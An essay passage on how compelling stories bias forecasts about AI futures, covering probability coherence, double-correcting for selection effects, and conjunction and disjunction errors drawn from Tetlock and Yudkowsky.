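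Imagining many futures can also make predictions worse. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that open-minded experts generally predict better than those attached to one theory. Econlib (2006) describes an exception in his book, involving exercises that consultants use to make business clients imagine a wider range of futures. Each future can start to seem likely once somebody has told its story. A reader who gives 50% to a takeover, 40% to a treaty and 30% to a plateau, and thinks no two can happen together, has assigned a total of 120% and needs to lower at least one of them.

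Training can reduce such errors. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The lessons taught more than how to consider alternatives, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from doing that.

### The opposite mistake

Making a good story doesn't make a future less likely, though readers who know about selection may start to mark down every exciting one. The filters affect which futures people write and share, not which one happens. In the example of the undecided reader, another dramatic scenario was weak evidence that people expect drama, but it wasn't evidence against a dramatic future.

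It is easy to correct for selection twice by mistake. If forecasters give a dramatic future a 20% chance, that figure comes from asking them directly, not from counting stories. A reader who still divides the odds by 10 to allow for selection will end up at 2.4%. Forecasters read stories too, so their estimates may contain some of the bias, but the weak effects of stories on AI experts give no reason to think the bias is close to tenfold.

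Exciting scenarios also sometimes come true. As Kestin and Soares point out, AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. Anyone who dismissed the idea as science fiction would have been more wrong than the forecasters.

Detail can also mislead in comforting stories. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, warns about assurances that a technology is safe because of five separate facts, any of which could be fatal if false. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, all five are true only 59% of the time. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also depends on several separate things going right. By contrast, if any one of five safeguards is enough and each independently works half the time, all five fail together only 3% of the time.

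Yudkowsky adds that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 52%. A reader can therefore correctly judge each of seven disaster scenarios unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that disaster is unlikely overall.

Uneventful experience can have the same effect. Yudkowsky cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Someone who has watched several years of AI releases cause only minor trouble could make the same mistake about the next release, particularly if it is much more capable than earlier models.
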